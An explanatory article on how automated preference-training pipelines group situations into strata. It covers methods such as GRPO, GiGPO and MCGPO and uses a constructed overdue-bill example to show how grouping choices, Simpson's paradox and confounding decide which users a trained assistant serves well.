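# Grouping choices in automated preference construction and the value judgments they carry

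## How a pipeline builds preferences without asking anyone

Preference training teaches a language model, such as a chat assistant, to favour some answers over others once it can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same situation and a label marking the one to favour. In early systems, a person read both responses and picked the better one. Automated preference construction uses a rule instead. A pipeline, meaning a chain of programs that turns raw records into training data, groups situations it treats as alike, checks what happened after different responses, and labels the pairs accordingly.

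Cost is a major reason to automate preference labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating another response is cheap but getting a person to judge it is not. Automated labels have not replaced human ones, though. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that academic studies find synthetic preference data perform about as well as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive asset.

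A program that builds preferences from a log of thousands of situations needs a rule for which ones are alike, and someone has to write that rule. A person comparing two answers to the same prompt doesn't need such a rule, because only a single situation is involved.

### From a pair to a trained model

Most preference training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score $r$. The probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

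$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

A reward model learns such scores from preference pairs. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small extra layer on top of a language model turns its final internal state into a single number, and training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so pairs scored in the wrong order influence training most. The finished reward model then scores new responses from the language model being trained, which learns to produce responses that score higher.

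The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences. Pairs built within single prompts therefore contain no information about whether one user got a better answer than another user did. Any such information that a reward model's scores seem to contain is a by-product of how the network generalizes.

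The formula also assumes that preferences add up. If A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, A has to beat C by two points, or about 88% of the time. Real preferences can break this rule even when they put the three responses in a consistent order. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) shows that a bigger network does not fix this, because no assignment of a single score to each response can fit such preferences. It also cites earlier work that attributes part of the problem to pooling, where the combined preferences of different people form a cycle.

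Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability a frozen reference copy gives it, and $\beta$ is a constant. It then puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula.

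Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response with the average of a group instead of forming pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, sampled 64 responses to each mathematics question and scored them. Responses sampled for the same prompt make up a rollout group, and a response's reward minus the group's average is its group-relative advantage (the original method also divides by the group's standard deviation). If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 16 of the 64 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes a response more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. If all 64 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

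The comparison within the set therefore becomes a training weight, which is close to using a preference pair. *BranPO* (2026) has a search agent continue several times from the same half-finished attempt, and treats a good and a bad continuation as an implicit preference pair inside a GRPO-style update. Under either method, what a response gains or loses depends on the other responses it is compared with.

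### Pairs from guardrail verdicts

The simplest real case comes from web agents, which are language models that operate a browser by clicking and typing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) builds preference pairs for a web agent using a guardrail that marks each step PASS or FAIL. The log records each step's page address, a short fingerprint of the page's structure, the goal, the action and the verdict. A program groups the steps by address, fingerprint and goal. When two steps in a group come from different attempts and one passed while the other failed, the passing action becomes the chosen response and the failing action becomes the rejected response. In Verma's example, the goal called for a priority of High, and an action that set the field to Low failed. Training on this pair teaches the model to prefer High to Low on that page, for that goal.

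A stratum is a set of situations that the pipeline treats as alike. The grouping key is the set of recorded features that determine a situation's stratum, and here it has three parts. Verma's code pairs every passing action in a stratum with every failing one, so three passes and two failures yield six pairs. Twenty passes and no failures yield none. A page that only one attempt reached cannot yield any pairs either.

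The pipeline compares individual steps, although whole attempts would be easier to compare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called AgentQ that runs the same task several times, scores each run by executing it, and pairs the best run with the worst. Verma objects that a failed run is usually correct apart from one bad step, so pairing whole runs teaches the model to avoid the good steps as well. He estimates that this lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. That figure comes from work on a different method, TGPO, so it is better evidence that pairing whole runs hurts performance than of how much it would hurt this agent.

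The guardrail case involves almost no judgment about people, because the goal specifies High and nobody loses when the model learns to enter High. But this depends on the goal being in both the key and the prompt. Suppose it is in neither, and that of a hundred attempts on the same page, ninety were for users who wanted High and ten for users who wanted Low, with the agent choosing each setting half the time. The passes are now 45 Highs and 5 Lows, and the failures are 45 Lows and 5 Highs. Matching every pass with every failure gives 2,025 pairs that favour High, 25 that favour Low, and 450 that match an action with itself. A nine-to-one majority among the users has become an 81-to-one majority in the training data, which barely reflects the users who wanted Low, even though the guardrail judged every step correctly.

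### The procedure in five steps

Here a value judgment means a choice that the data cannot settle and that changes who is served well. Choosing a fingerprinting function for a web page doesn't qualify because it leaves no user better or worse off, even though the data cannot settle it. Whether a form went through does affect how well a user is served, but it can be checked in the log. Dropping the goal from the key is a value judgment because it affects how well users who wanted Low are served, and the log cannot settle whether they should have their own stratum.

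With that definition the whole procedure comes down to five steps, and each involves at least one such judgment.

1. Record situations. The pipeline stores some features of each situation, the response, and something about what followed. A web agent's log may hold the page and the goal and nothing about the person who set the goal. Recording decides which needs the pipeline is able to notice at all, since a feature missing from the log cannot separate anybody from anybody later on.

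2. Assign strata by a grouping key. The key can be as loose as "the same task", as in AgentQ, or as tight as an identical page. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) manufactures its matches: it takes an agent's history up to the point where the agent could call on a stored skill, then forces one continuation that uses the skill and one that skips it. The key decides which differences between people and their requests count, and which ones the comparison will ignore.

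3. Score responses. The score may be a guardrail's verdict, the result of running some code, or a mark from another language model. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) needs no separate score. It draws four candidate actions from the model in training and sets the ones that differ from an expert's action against it, on the assumption that the expert was right. An action that uses the same tool with the same arguments does not count as different, whatever its formatting. Scoring decides whose idea of success the model will pursue.

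4. Rank inside each stratum. Pass beats fail and best beats worst, but a pipeline can also order responses by a mixed rule, as *Skill or Skip?* does with outcome and efficiency together. Most pipelines that start from ratings then discard the size of the gap, as Lambert reports, so a response that wins by 5 to 2 gets the same label as one that wins by 5 to 4. Ranking decides how big a difference must be to count as a preference, and whether a large benefit to a user counts for more than a slight one.

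5. Combine the strata. All the pairs or weights end up in a single training run, where a stratum with more pairs pulls harder unless somebody corrects for it. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, did correct for it. People had ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which makes between 6 and 36 pairs, and the developers averaged the pairs so that each prompt counted once. Their reason was a technical one, to stop the reward model from overfitting. Pooling without strata has its own hazard, since it can reverse a ranking that holds in every stratum (Simpson's paradox). Combining decides how much a gain for the people in one stratum may cost the people in another.

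In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices affect the finished model by varying them one at a time in a pipeline where a language model scored every response from 0 to 9. A simpler way of scoring added 1.78 points to the average over six benchmarks, better selection of instructions added 1.07, and better construction of the pairs added 2.46, for a total gain of 5.31 points over ordinary preference data.

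The selection rule favoured instructions on which responses from different models got similar marks, with a variance of at most 1.5, over those where the marks varied widely. Using this rule raised benchmark scores. But the choice of response may matter most to the person asking when some models handle a request well and others badly, and an average over benchmarks cannot show whether such people lost anything. The experiment is good evidence that construction choices have real effects, but like most work of this kind, it does not examine who bears them.

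### Two logs about an overdue bill

A web form with a stated goal is too simple to show the harder judgments, so the following sections use a constructed example. People write to an assistant for help with an overdue bill. Some have a routine need, meaning they missed the due date but can pay, and others have a hardship need, meaning they cannot pay the bill in full. The assistant can send Reply A, which gives short standard instructions for paying, or Reply B, which asks about the person's income and lists hardship aid. The log records the need, the reply, and whether the problem was resolved. The need is set before the assistant replies.

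Log 1 comes from past use. Nobody randomized the replies, so who got which one depended on how the service chose them at the time. Each cell gives the number of resolved cases out of all cases that received that reply.

| Log 1 (past use, not randomized) | Reply A: resolved | Reply B: resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Routine need | 648 of 720 | 76 of 80 |
| Hardship need | 4 of 20 | 72 of 180 |

In Log 2 a random draw picked the reply, and within each need the two replies went to equal numbers of people.

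| Log 2 (randomized) | Reply A: resolved | Reply B: resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Routine need | 414 of 450 | 396 of 450 |
| Hardship need | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Each log holds 1,000 cases. A grouping key that includes the need splits each log into two strata, and a key that leaves it out puts all 1,000 cases in one stratum.

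## Choosing what counts as the same situation

The two logs about overdue bills can be split on only one feature, the need. Real logs have many features, and designers choose among them in different ways.

Most new grouping keys come from work on agents. A model attempts one task several times, and the pipeline splits these attempts into smaller groups so that it can compare single steps instead of whole attempts. Because every attempt has the same goal, a bad key can waste training but cannot sacrifice one user's goal to another's. That can happen when someone applies the same key to a log of many people, whose goals may differ.

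| Key | Two situations count as alike when they share | What the key leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical state | the exact page or room description | how the agent got there |
| State summary | a few chosen fields, such as location and object held | every field that nobody chose |
| State plus task progress | those fields and the parts of the task already done | the order of doing them |
| Interaction history | the last few steps or tool calls | anything earlier |
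| Slots filled in by the agent | which details the agent has collected | what the details are |
| Embedding cluster | similar internal states of the model | whatever the model does not distinguish |
| Annotator identity | the person who judged | how annotators differ from one another |

All of these features are fixed before the response begins. Grouping by something the response changes, such as the number of searches an agent makes, raises a separate problem.

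### Identical states and shared histories

The simplest rule is to group choices made in identical states. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) search a group of rollouts for moments when the agent faced exactly the same page, then compare what it did each time. Their method, GiGPO, finds these repeats with a lookup table, so it needs no extra rollouts.

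Their example comes from WebShop, a mock online store. Two attempts reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In the other, the agent moves on to the next page of results and fails. The search page came up three times across the two attempts, so the stratum holds three actions. An action gets less credit the more steps there are between it and the final reward, so clicking the first item ranks highest, clicking the second item ranks below it, and moving to the next page ranks last.

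That order looks sensible, but the sizes of the scores can still favour a mistake. Suppose the reward shrinks by 5% per step and the purchase comes one step after the right click. The three actions then score 0.95, 0.86 and 0, with an average of 0.60. The wrong item scores 0.25 above the average because that attempt later recovered, so the comparison pushes the model towards a mistaken click. GiGPO still beat ordinary GRPO by more than 9% on WebShop and more than 12% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

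An identical-state key leaves out the past, but an agent's prompt usually includes its last few steps, so two visits to the same page can come from different prompts. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distorts GiGPO's comparisons and found a notable bias. The obvious fix is to compare only steps whose recent history also matches, but this is hard because fewer steps then have a partner. The table gives the paper's figures for the share of steps with at least one partner, for a small model that remembers four past steps.

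| Past steps that must match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

Training only on the fully matched steps failed, so HGPO keeps all the levels. Each step belongs to several nested groups, from "same page" to "same page and same last four steps", and its final advantage is a weighted average across them. With four remembered steps, the weights from loosest to strictest are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Weighting the stricter groups even more heavily lowered the scores, presumably because the strictest groups are so small that their averages are mostly noise.

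Nested grouping raised WebShop success from 73.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters gained only 1.5 percentage points, and on unfamiliar household tasks it did very slightly worse than with GiGPO. He et al. suggest that small models wander more, so their histories differ more and matching those histories helps more.

In some settings, steps can be matched only by their history. A code repository doesn't change while an agent searches it, so a key based on the repository's state would put every step into one stratum. *A²Agent* (Kim, Bae et al., 2026) groups steps by the last few tool calls and their arguments. In its training data, the same action appeared in 3.29 different histories on average, which gives some idea of how much a key without history would merge. The drawback is that two agents that have opened the same two files in opposite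 orders can land in different strata, although they have read the same code.

### Keys built from what the agent knows

A key can be based on what the agent knows, regardless of how it learned it. *KnowGPO* (2026) groups a search agent's steps by which of the facts needed for the answer the agent already has, then credits each step for the facts it adds. This would put the two file readers back in the same group. The method requires a list of the needed facts, and it treats two situations as the same if they differ only in something missing from that list.

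In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the key from a note the agent writes. They train assistants on shopping and travel requests from a simulated customer, and blank out some of the customer's sentences to imitate people who leave things unsaid. Free-text conversations almost never match word for word, so a key based on identical histories groups almost no turns together. Instead, the agent writes down before each action what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. A fixed rule turns this note into a key made up of the pending task, the details already known and the result of the last tool call. The pipeline keeps a stratum only if at least three attempts reach it. Under that rule, 30% of turns had a stratum early in training and 48% did at the end.

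The key includes which details the agent has noted, but not their values. An agent that has noted a party of two is therefore in the same situation as one that has noted a party of six. This does little harm within a single task because there is only one simulated customer, so if two attempts have different party sizes, one is probably wrong. In a log of real bookings, the same key would group together people who want different things.

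An agent can also misreport its own situation. In the tests that led to the method, agents flagged as missing about half of the details they had received. The key still helped, and the smaller model's success rate with hard-to-hear customers on a set of booking tasks reached 76.8%, against 72.0% for GRPO. The two methods had different starting points, because the new method began with a model already trained on 33 of its own dialogues. But another method with the same initial training reached only 57.9%, so that training alone doesn't explain the gain.

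Grouping by embedding cluster removes even the written note. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *BiPACE*, represent each step by the model's internal state just before it answers, a long list of numbers, and put two steps in the same stratum when their lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. They argue that GiGPO's exact matching is too strict, the opposite of HGPO's criticism, because a trivial change in wording separates pages that call for the same action. Early in training, 34.2% of GiGPO's strata held a single step and so taught the model nothing. With clusters, the figure was 17.3%.

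A key can be too strict about one feature and too loose about another, so keys don't lie on a single scale from loose to strict. An identical-state key separates states that differ only in wording, which rarely matters, and groups states with different histories, which often matter. Success on ALFWorld rose from 90.8% to 97.1% with the larger model, although some of that gain comes from a second change Wang and colleagues made, which was to compute a separate average for each kind of action.

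Clustering groups situations that the model already treats alike, a weakness that grows when the method is used beyond a single task. A model that has not learned to distinguish a person who forgot a bill from a person who can't pay it would tend to put both in one cluster, and comparisons within that cluster would not teach it the difference.

Other designs match situations less strictly. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) drops strata and lets every step count towards every comparison, weighted by how many distinctive words the two pages share. *STAPO* (2026) matches structured pages exactly and free text by similarity. Both still require someone to decide what makes two texts similar, and shared words are a poor guide when "I can pay" and "I can't pay" differ by one word.

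### Matching on progress, with evidence for both actions

In one ALFWorld household task, the agent must put two rolls of toilet paper in a drawer. In two attempts, it reaches the same countertop empty-handed, with nothing in the drawer yet and about the same number of steps left. A grouping key built from those features counts the two visits as the same situation. But in one attempt the agent has already picked up a roll and left it by the toilet, so it has already located one of the two it needs. If that attempt succeeds, the comparison credits the whole advantage to the agent's action at the countertop, even though part of it came from finding the roll earlier.

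Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use this case to argue for putting progress into the key. Their method, MCGPO, has a key with three parts:

- a summary of the state before the action, such as the location and what the agent is holding;
- rubric progress, meaning which items on a task checklist the agent has already met (picking up a roll is one of them);
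- enabled criteria, meaning the items that it has not met but now could, because everything they depend on is in place.

The third part follows from the second by fixed rules. With progress in the key, the two countertop visits fall into different strata.

The state summary has an exact version and a coarse version, and the pipeline tries the exact one first. On WebShop, the exact version contains the page, the search query, the product and the selected options. The coarse version replaces these with the page type, a rough score for how well the product fits the request, and whether the price is acceptable. The checklist part is the same in both.

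The model attempts each task eight times, and the pipeline splits the attempts into two fixed halves of four. A candidate pair consists of two attempts from one half that reached the same context and took different actions. The label comes from the other half, which must contain at least one attempt for each of the two actions in that same context. If the exact version of the key doesn't match attempts for both actions, the pipeline tries the coarse version, and if that also fails, it drops the pair. When both actions are matched, it labels the action with the higher success rate in the other half as preferred. The halves then swap roles.

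Suppose two attempts in the first half reach the same kind of product page, and the agent buys in one and goes back to search in the other. In the second half, an attempt where the agent bought from that kind of page succeeded, and one where it went back failed. The pipeline then labels buying as the better action for the pair in the first half, regardless of how those two attempts turned out. Without the split, an attempt that succeeded by luck would help label its own action as good.

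Each pair then gets an evidence weight:

$$c = |\hat{u}| \cdot \frac{n}{n+2} \cdot q$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the difference between the two success rates, $n$ is the number of attempts behind the less-supported action, and $q$ is 1 for an exact match and 0.7 for a coarse one. The pair above has a difference of 1, one attempt behind each action and a coarse match, so its weight is $1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.23$. With four attempts in total, the less-supported action can have at most two behind it, so no pair can weigh more than 0.5. Pairs whose actions have equal success rates drop out.

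Two of these design choices have good support. In control experiments on WebShop with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, taking the labels from the other half raised success by about 2.4 points, and the evidence weights raised it by about 1.6. Both gains appeared in all three training runs.

The overall gains are more mixed. The baseline is GraphGPO, which credits a step for bringing the agent closer to a success seen in another attempt. With two sizes of the older Qwen2.5 model, MCGPO added 1.04 and 1.46 points on ALFWorld, and 1.09 and 0.47 on WebShop. Three runs per setting are too few to distinguish these gains from chance, and the 95% intervals all include zero. With two sizes of Qwen3, MCGPO added 3.96 and 5.16 points on WebShop, and all six paired runs improved. Some of the WebShop gain comes from extra information, because the checklist uses the store's own scoring system during training. When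 the baseline received the same information as an additional reward, MCGPO led by 2.29 and 2.66 points. Those are probably the fairest figures for what the pairs themselves contribute.

Zhang and colleagues also trained with only the state in the key, and with only the checklist. The full key beat both by roughly 4 to 10 points. In all four settings, both partial keys also scored below the baseline, which used no such pairs. On ALFWorld with the small model, they reached 85.6% and 87.8%, against 92.6% for the baseline. Taken at face value, pairs from a poor key are worse than no pairs. However, when the researchers replayed a sample of saved batches, the state-only key produced the same pairs as the full key. The two keys did diverge over the course of training, but it is hard to see how such a large gap arose, and the result needs repeating.

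### What 1,990 pairs rested on

The most useful part of the paper may be its audit of the pairs. Across three WebShop runs with the small Qwen2.5 model, 96,000 attempts produced 1,990 accepted pairs, about one per 48. Almost a third of the training updates had no accepted pairs.

| What happened to the pair's own attempts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt with the preferred action succeeded, the other failed | 1,093 | 55% |
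| The reverse | 124 | 6% |
| Both ended the same way | 773 | 39% |

When the two outcomes differed, the label favoured the successful attempt 90% of the time. That is a good rate for labels made without using those outcomes. It doesn't show that the preferred action caused the success, because everything the agent did afterwards also affected the outcome.

In 1,547 pairs, about 78% of the total, the evidence for the less-supported action came from a single attempt. Matching on the coarse key produced 91% of the pairs. Exact matching gives the fairest comparisons the designers could define, but it finds few pairs on WebShop. In a separate sample of 640 attempts, it yielded 16 supported pairs, while coarse matching yielded 98.

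In Log 1 from the overdue-bill example, any case that got Reply A can be compared with any case that got Reply B. Suppose the log also records each case's bill type (one of four) and region (one of five), and that the cases are spread evenly across both.

| Key | Strata | Possible A–B comparisons | Hardship cases with Reply A, per hardship stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 192,400 | no separate hardship stratum |
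| Need | 2 | 61,200 | 20 |
| Need and bill type | 8 | 15,300 | 5 |
| Need, bill type and region | 40 | 3,060 | 1 |

Adding the need removes 131,200 comparisons, all between a person with a routine need and a person in hardship, which is a clear improvement. Adding the bill type may be one too, since aid for rent differs from aid for a phone bill. But each hardship stratum now has only five people who received Reply A. Their overall success rate is 20%, an average of one resolved problem per stratum. In a stratum with one success, a single different outcome would double the rate or reduce it to zero.

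With the region added, each hardship stratum has one person who got Reply A and nine who got Reply B. If that one person's problem was resolved, Reply A has a 100% success rate in the stratum. The comparison for people with routine needs is less affected, because even their finest strata have 36 people who got Reply A and 4 who got Reply B. Adding a field like this makes the comparison fairer for everyone in principle, but the evidence about the smaller group runs out first.

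An evidence weight like MCGPO's accounts for limited evidence by giving less weight to a label that rests on one person. It also gives people less influence on training when the log contains few others like them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong label would harm them, which the formula does not include.

### Ranking within one annotator

A key can also group judgments by the person who made them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such a key to estimate how strong each preference was, which the usual labels leave out. It bases the estimate on how long the person took, since people tend to decide faster when the choice is clear. Because some people are slower than others, it treats each annotator as a stratum and sorts that person's judgments from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to leave a bigger gap between the scores of the winning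 and losing responses when the judgment was quicker. Each stratum contains judgments about pairs of responses, whereas the strata in the agent methods contain single actions.

ResponseRank uses only the order within a stratum, so it works without a conversion from seconds to strength of preference, provided that each person answers faster when their preference is stronger. In synthetic tests, where the researchers knew the true preferences and gave every artificial annotator a different speed, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. When they put all the judgments into one ranking, most of the advantage disappeared.

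Within-annotator ranking assumes that differences in speed between people reflect habit and carry no information about how much they care. Suppose one annotator takes 2, 3 and 4 seconds over three judgments, and another takes 20, 30 and 40. The method treats the 2-second and 20-second judgments alike, as each person's strongest preference. This is right if the second annotator reads slowly, but if that person was slow because all three choices were close, the method treats a weak preference as a strong one. It also understates some of the preferences of someone who cares deeply about every question, because it compares their judgments only with each other. The method trains one shared reward model as well, which amounts to assuming that all annotators judge by the same underlying scale of value.

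On MultiPref, a set of real judgments from 227 crowdworkers, response times did poorly even when ranked within each annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that other questions the workers had to answer on the same screen distorted the timings. The best signal was agreement among the four people who judged each pair, which raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points without using annotator strata. The data savings from ranking within annotators have therefore been shown only for simulated people.

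### Matched histories in advertising

The work closest to a log of real customers is *LangBP* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com. It trains a system that sets bids and price corrections for advertisers. A past campaign can't be rerun with a different bid, so *LangBP* compares two past periods that were nearly alike. Both must have the same advertiser, campaign step and budget setting, and their recent histories must be similar. A separate model predicts how well each period should have gone given its circumstances. The preferred action is the one from the period that beat its prediction by more.

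Requiring the same advertiser on both sides makes this a demanding key. It removes every stable difference between advertisers, such as size or reputation, without anyone having to list them. But the researchers state that matching does not remove unobserved confounding. A confounder is a feature fixed before the response that affects both which response was given and the outcome. For example, an advertiser might raise its bids in the week it launches a popular product. If the launch isn't in the log, the two periods look alike, and the higher bids get credit for the product's effect.

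The scoring model trained on these pairs picked the preferred action in 85.7% of validation pairs, but in only 58.2% when the researchers shuffled the contexts. The drop shows that the model uses the context. It can't show that the labels are right, because the same matching rule produced the validation labels. A hidden product launch, for example, would distort the training and validation labels in the same way. A week-long live experiment provides better evidence. The revenue that advertisers earned from their ads rose by 3.34%, though that figure covers the whole system, of which the matched pairs are one component.

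### Two situations that someone would refuse to merge

No log records everything, so every key groups together some situations that differ. A practical way to test a key is to name two situations it groups together that an affected person would not accept as the same.

A key made of an overdue bill's amount and days late merges someone who forgot to pay with someone who has just lost a job. The person who lost the job would object, because instructions for paying are no use without the money. If the agent-written booking key had a slot for dietary needs, it would merge a vegetarian with a person who has a severe nut allergy whenever the agent had noted something for both. The person with the allergy would not want the pipeline to learn how carefully to check a menu from cases where a mistake meant only a disappointing dinner. Merging the two countertop visits makes the agent worse at its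 chores but wrongs nobody, so that choice is technical.

An objection doesn't always mean the key should change. If the same reply is better for both people, merging them does no harm and doubles the evidence. If one of them belongs to a group of twenty, a separate stratum may have too few cases to trust, so it may be better to collect more before splitting. Designers may also miss the pair that matters, so people who have been behind on a bill should help look for it. If the log never stored the difference they point to, the pipeline has to start recording it.

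## When grouping reverses the ranking

Adding the need to the grouping key changes which reply wins in Log 1. With all 1,000 cases in one stratum, Reply A resolved 652 of its 740 cases (88.1%) and Reply B resolved 148 of its 260 (56.9%), so a pipeline would train the assistant to send A. With the cases split by need, B did better in both strata, resolving 95% of routine cases against A's 90% and 40% of hardship cases against A's 20%.

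This is Simpson's paradox. B's overall rate is low because the service sent B mostly to hardship cases, which are hard to resolve with either reply. These made up 180 of B's 260 cases but only 20 of A's 740.

A fairer comparison gives both replies the same mix of needs. In the log as a whole, 80% of people had a routine need and 20% had a hardship need, so the rates become

$$A:\; 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 76\%, \qquad B:\; 0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 84\%.$$

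B is now 8 points ahead, while the pooled comparison had it 31 points behind.

The same error shows up in the preference pairs when a pipeline matches every resolved case with every unresolved case that got the other reply.

| People in the pair | Pairs favouring A | Pairs favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Same need | 3,024 | 6,624 |
| Different needs | 70,000 | 6,400 |
| All | 73,024 | 13,024 |

The pooled pairs favour A by 5.6 to 1, a lead of 1.7 points in Bradley-Terry scores, but pairs within one need favour B by 2.2 to 1, a lead of 0.8 points. Almost all the pairs favouring A (69,984 of them) match someone who could pay and got A with someone who couldn't pay and got B. The main difference between those two people is money, but training attributes the preference to the reply.

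Similar reversals occur in tests of recommender systems and in Berkeley's graduate admissions figures.

### The same table with a different story

Splitting the data isn't always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* recounts Edward Simpson's 1951 example, in which treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (about 61% to 57%) and women (44% to 40%), but the combined figures showed no benefit. Simpson trusted the separate figures in that example and the combined figures in another, about a deck of cards. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains that both choices were sensible because the variable used to split the data had a different causal role in each example.

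Log 1 can illustrate this with the same numbers. Suppose the first row counts people who didn't write to the service again after the reply, the second row counts people who did, and the two replies went to similar people. After Reply A, 720 of 740 people did not write again, compared with 80 of 260 after Reply B.

B still has the higher rate in each row, but sending B is now a mistake because it draws most people into longer exchanges, which usually fail. The pooled comparison, 88% to 57%, includes that harm, but the split comparison omits it because it compares people who wrote again only with others who wrote again.

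No statistical test on the table can settle whether to split it, since the table is the same in both stories. The designer has to know whether the rows describe something that came before the reply or something the reply caused. In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, Arah (2008) makes the same argument for epidemiology, where choosing between combined and separate figures means choosing which features to adjust for, and that takes causal knowledge.

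Pearl gives the reason in what he calls the sure-thing theorem. An action that makes a good outcome more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. Sending B does not change what anyone needs, so if B is better for both needs, it must be better overall. But sending B does change how many people write again, so doing better both among those who write again and among those who don't does not guarantee that B is better overall.

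A grouping key should therefore include confounders, and it should leave out post-response variables when the goal is to measure the total effect of a response.

Pearl's full test, the back-door criterion, uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A single feature passes if the response doesn't affect it, even indirectly, and if it blocks every path between response and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the response. Such paths carry associations that the response didn't cause. In Log 1, the need influences both the response and the outcome, which creates one such path, and grouping by need blocks it.

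The criterion is stricter than checking that a feature came first. Suppose an account is flagged if it is on the old billing system or if its owner has low savings. Each condition holds for half of all accounts, independently of the other. Accounts on the old system get Reply A, and the rest get Reply B. Both replies work equally well, resolving 40% of cases when the owner has low savings and 90% otherwise.

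When all accounts are pooled, both replies score 65%, which is the correct result. Among flagged accounts, A scores 65% and B scores 40%, because an account on the new system is flagged only if its owner has low savings. The unflagged accounts all got B, so they can't be used to compare the replies. A pipeline that includes the flag in its grouping key would therefore score A 25 points higher than B, even though the flag came before the reply.

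Adding fields to a key therefore doesn't steadily bring the result closer to the truth. Pearl constructs a case with five features where adding each one reverses the result, and the correct answer alternates between the result before the addition and the result after it.

Sometimes a designer wants only part of a response's effect. If scores tend to rise with length, comparing answers only within bands of similar length can stop a model from learning to pad. Length is a post-response variable, so this deliberately breaks the rule against grouping by such variables. The model also can't learn from those comparisons when a longer answer is better, as it may be when a person in hardship needs the full list of aid. The comparison may also be unfair, even if the replies were chosen at random, because people who write again after short instructions may have different problems from those who write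 again after a question about their income.

### Preference labels as the result of a treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference labels as the results of an experiment that nobody fully controlled, whereas most work on preference learning treats them as examples to fit. The treatment is the prompt and the two responses a person saw, and the outcome is the label. Each person would have given some label to any other pair, but the data contain only the labels for pairs they saw.

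Three assumptions together make the labels in the data a fair guide to those missing ones:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one this person would give to this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which texts a person sees is unrelated to what that person would prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

The second assumption easily fails when people write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on these labels can't separate jargon's fit to the topic from the experts' taste for it. The paper's remedy is to condition on the person's context, here expertise, which amounts to putting it in the key. Positivity then has to hold within each context, a requirement called overlap.

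A log of outcomes is more vulnerable to this kind of reversal than a set of human labels. In a labelled pair, one person judges both responses, so an easy case can't favour either one. In Log 1, the two sides of a pair come from different people, and any difference between those people can decide the label. Matching on need removes only one such difference. B's 40% understates how good it is if the service sent B to the worst-off people within the hardship group, and overstates it if the service picked the people most likely to qualify for aid.

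Log 1 has little overlap, because only 20 hardship cases got Reply A. With free text, full positivity is impossible, because no log holds every possible request with every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with the weaker condition that underlying features such as topic, tone and conciseness occur in all combinations. Reply B fails this condition because it always both asks about income and lists aid. The log can show that the two together helped, but not which of them did.

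Random assignment removes the confounding, but people's preferences still differ because of context the model doesn't have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a model trained on the average preference may then serve some groups of users badly. Log 2 has this hidden-context problem even though its replies were picked at random.

### Stratified GRPO: grouping on the number of searches

The clearest case of grouping on a post-response variable comes from research on search agents, which answer questions by querying a search engine. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stratified GRPO* that ordinary GRPO compares unlike things when it scores an attempt with no searches against one with three. They split each rollout group by the number of searches and compute advantages within each stratum.

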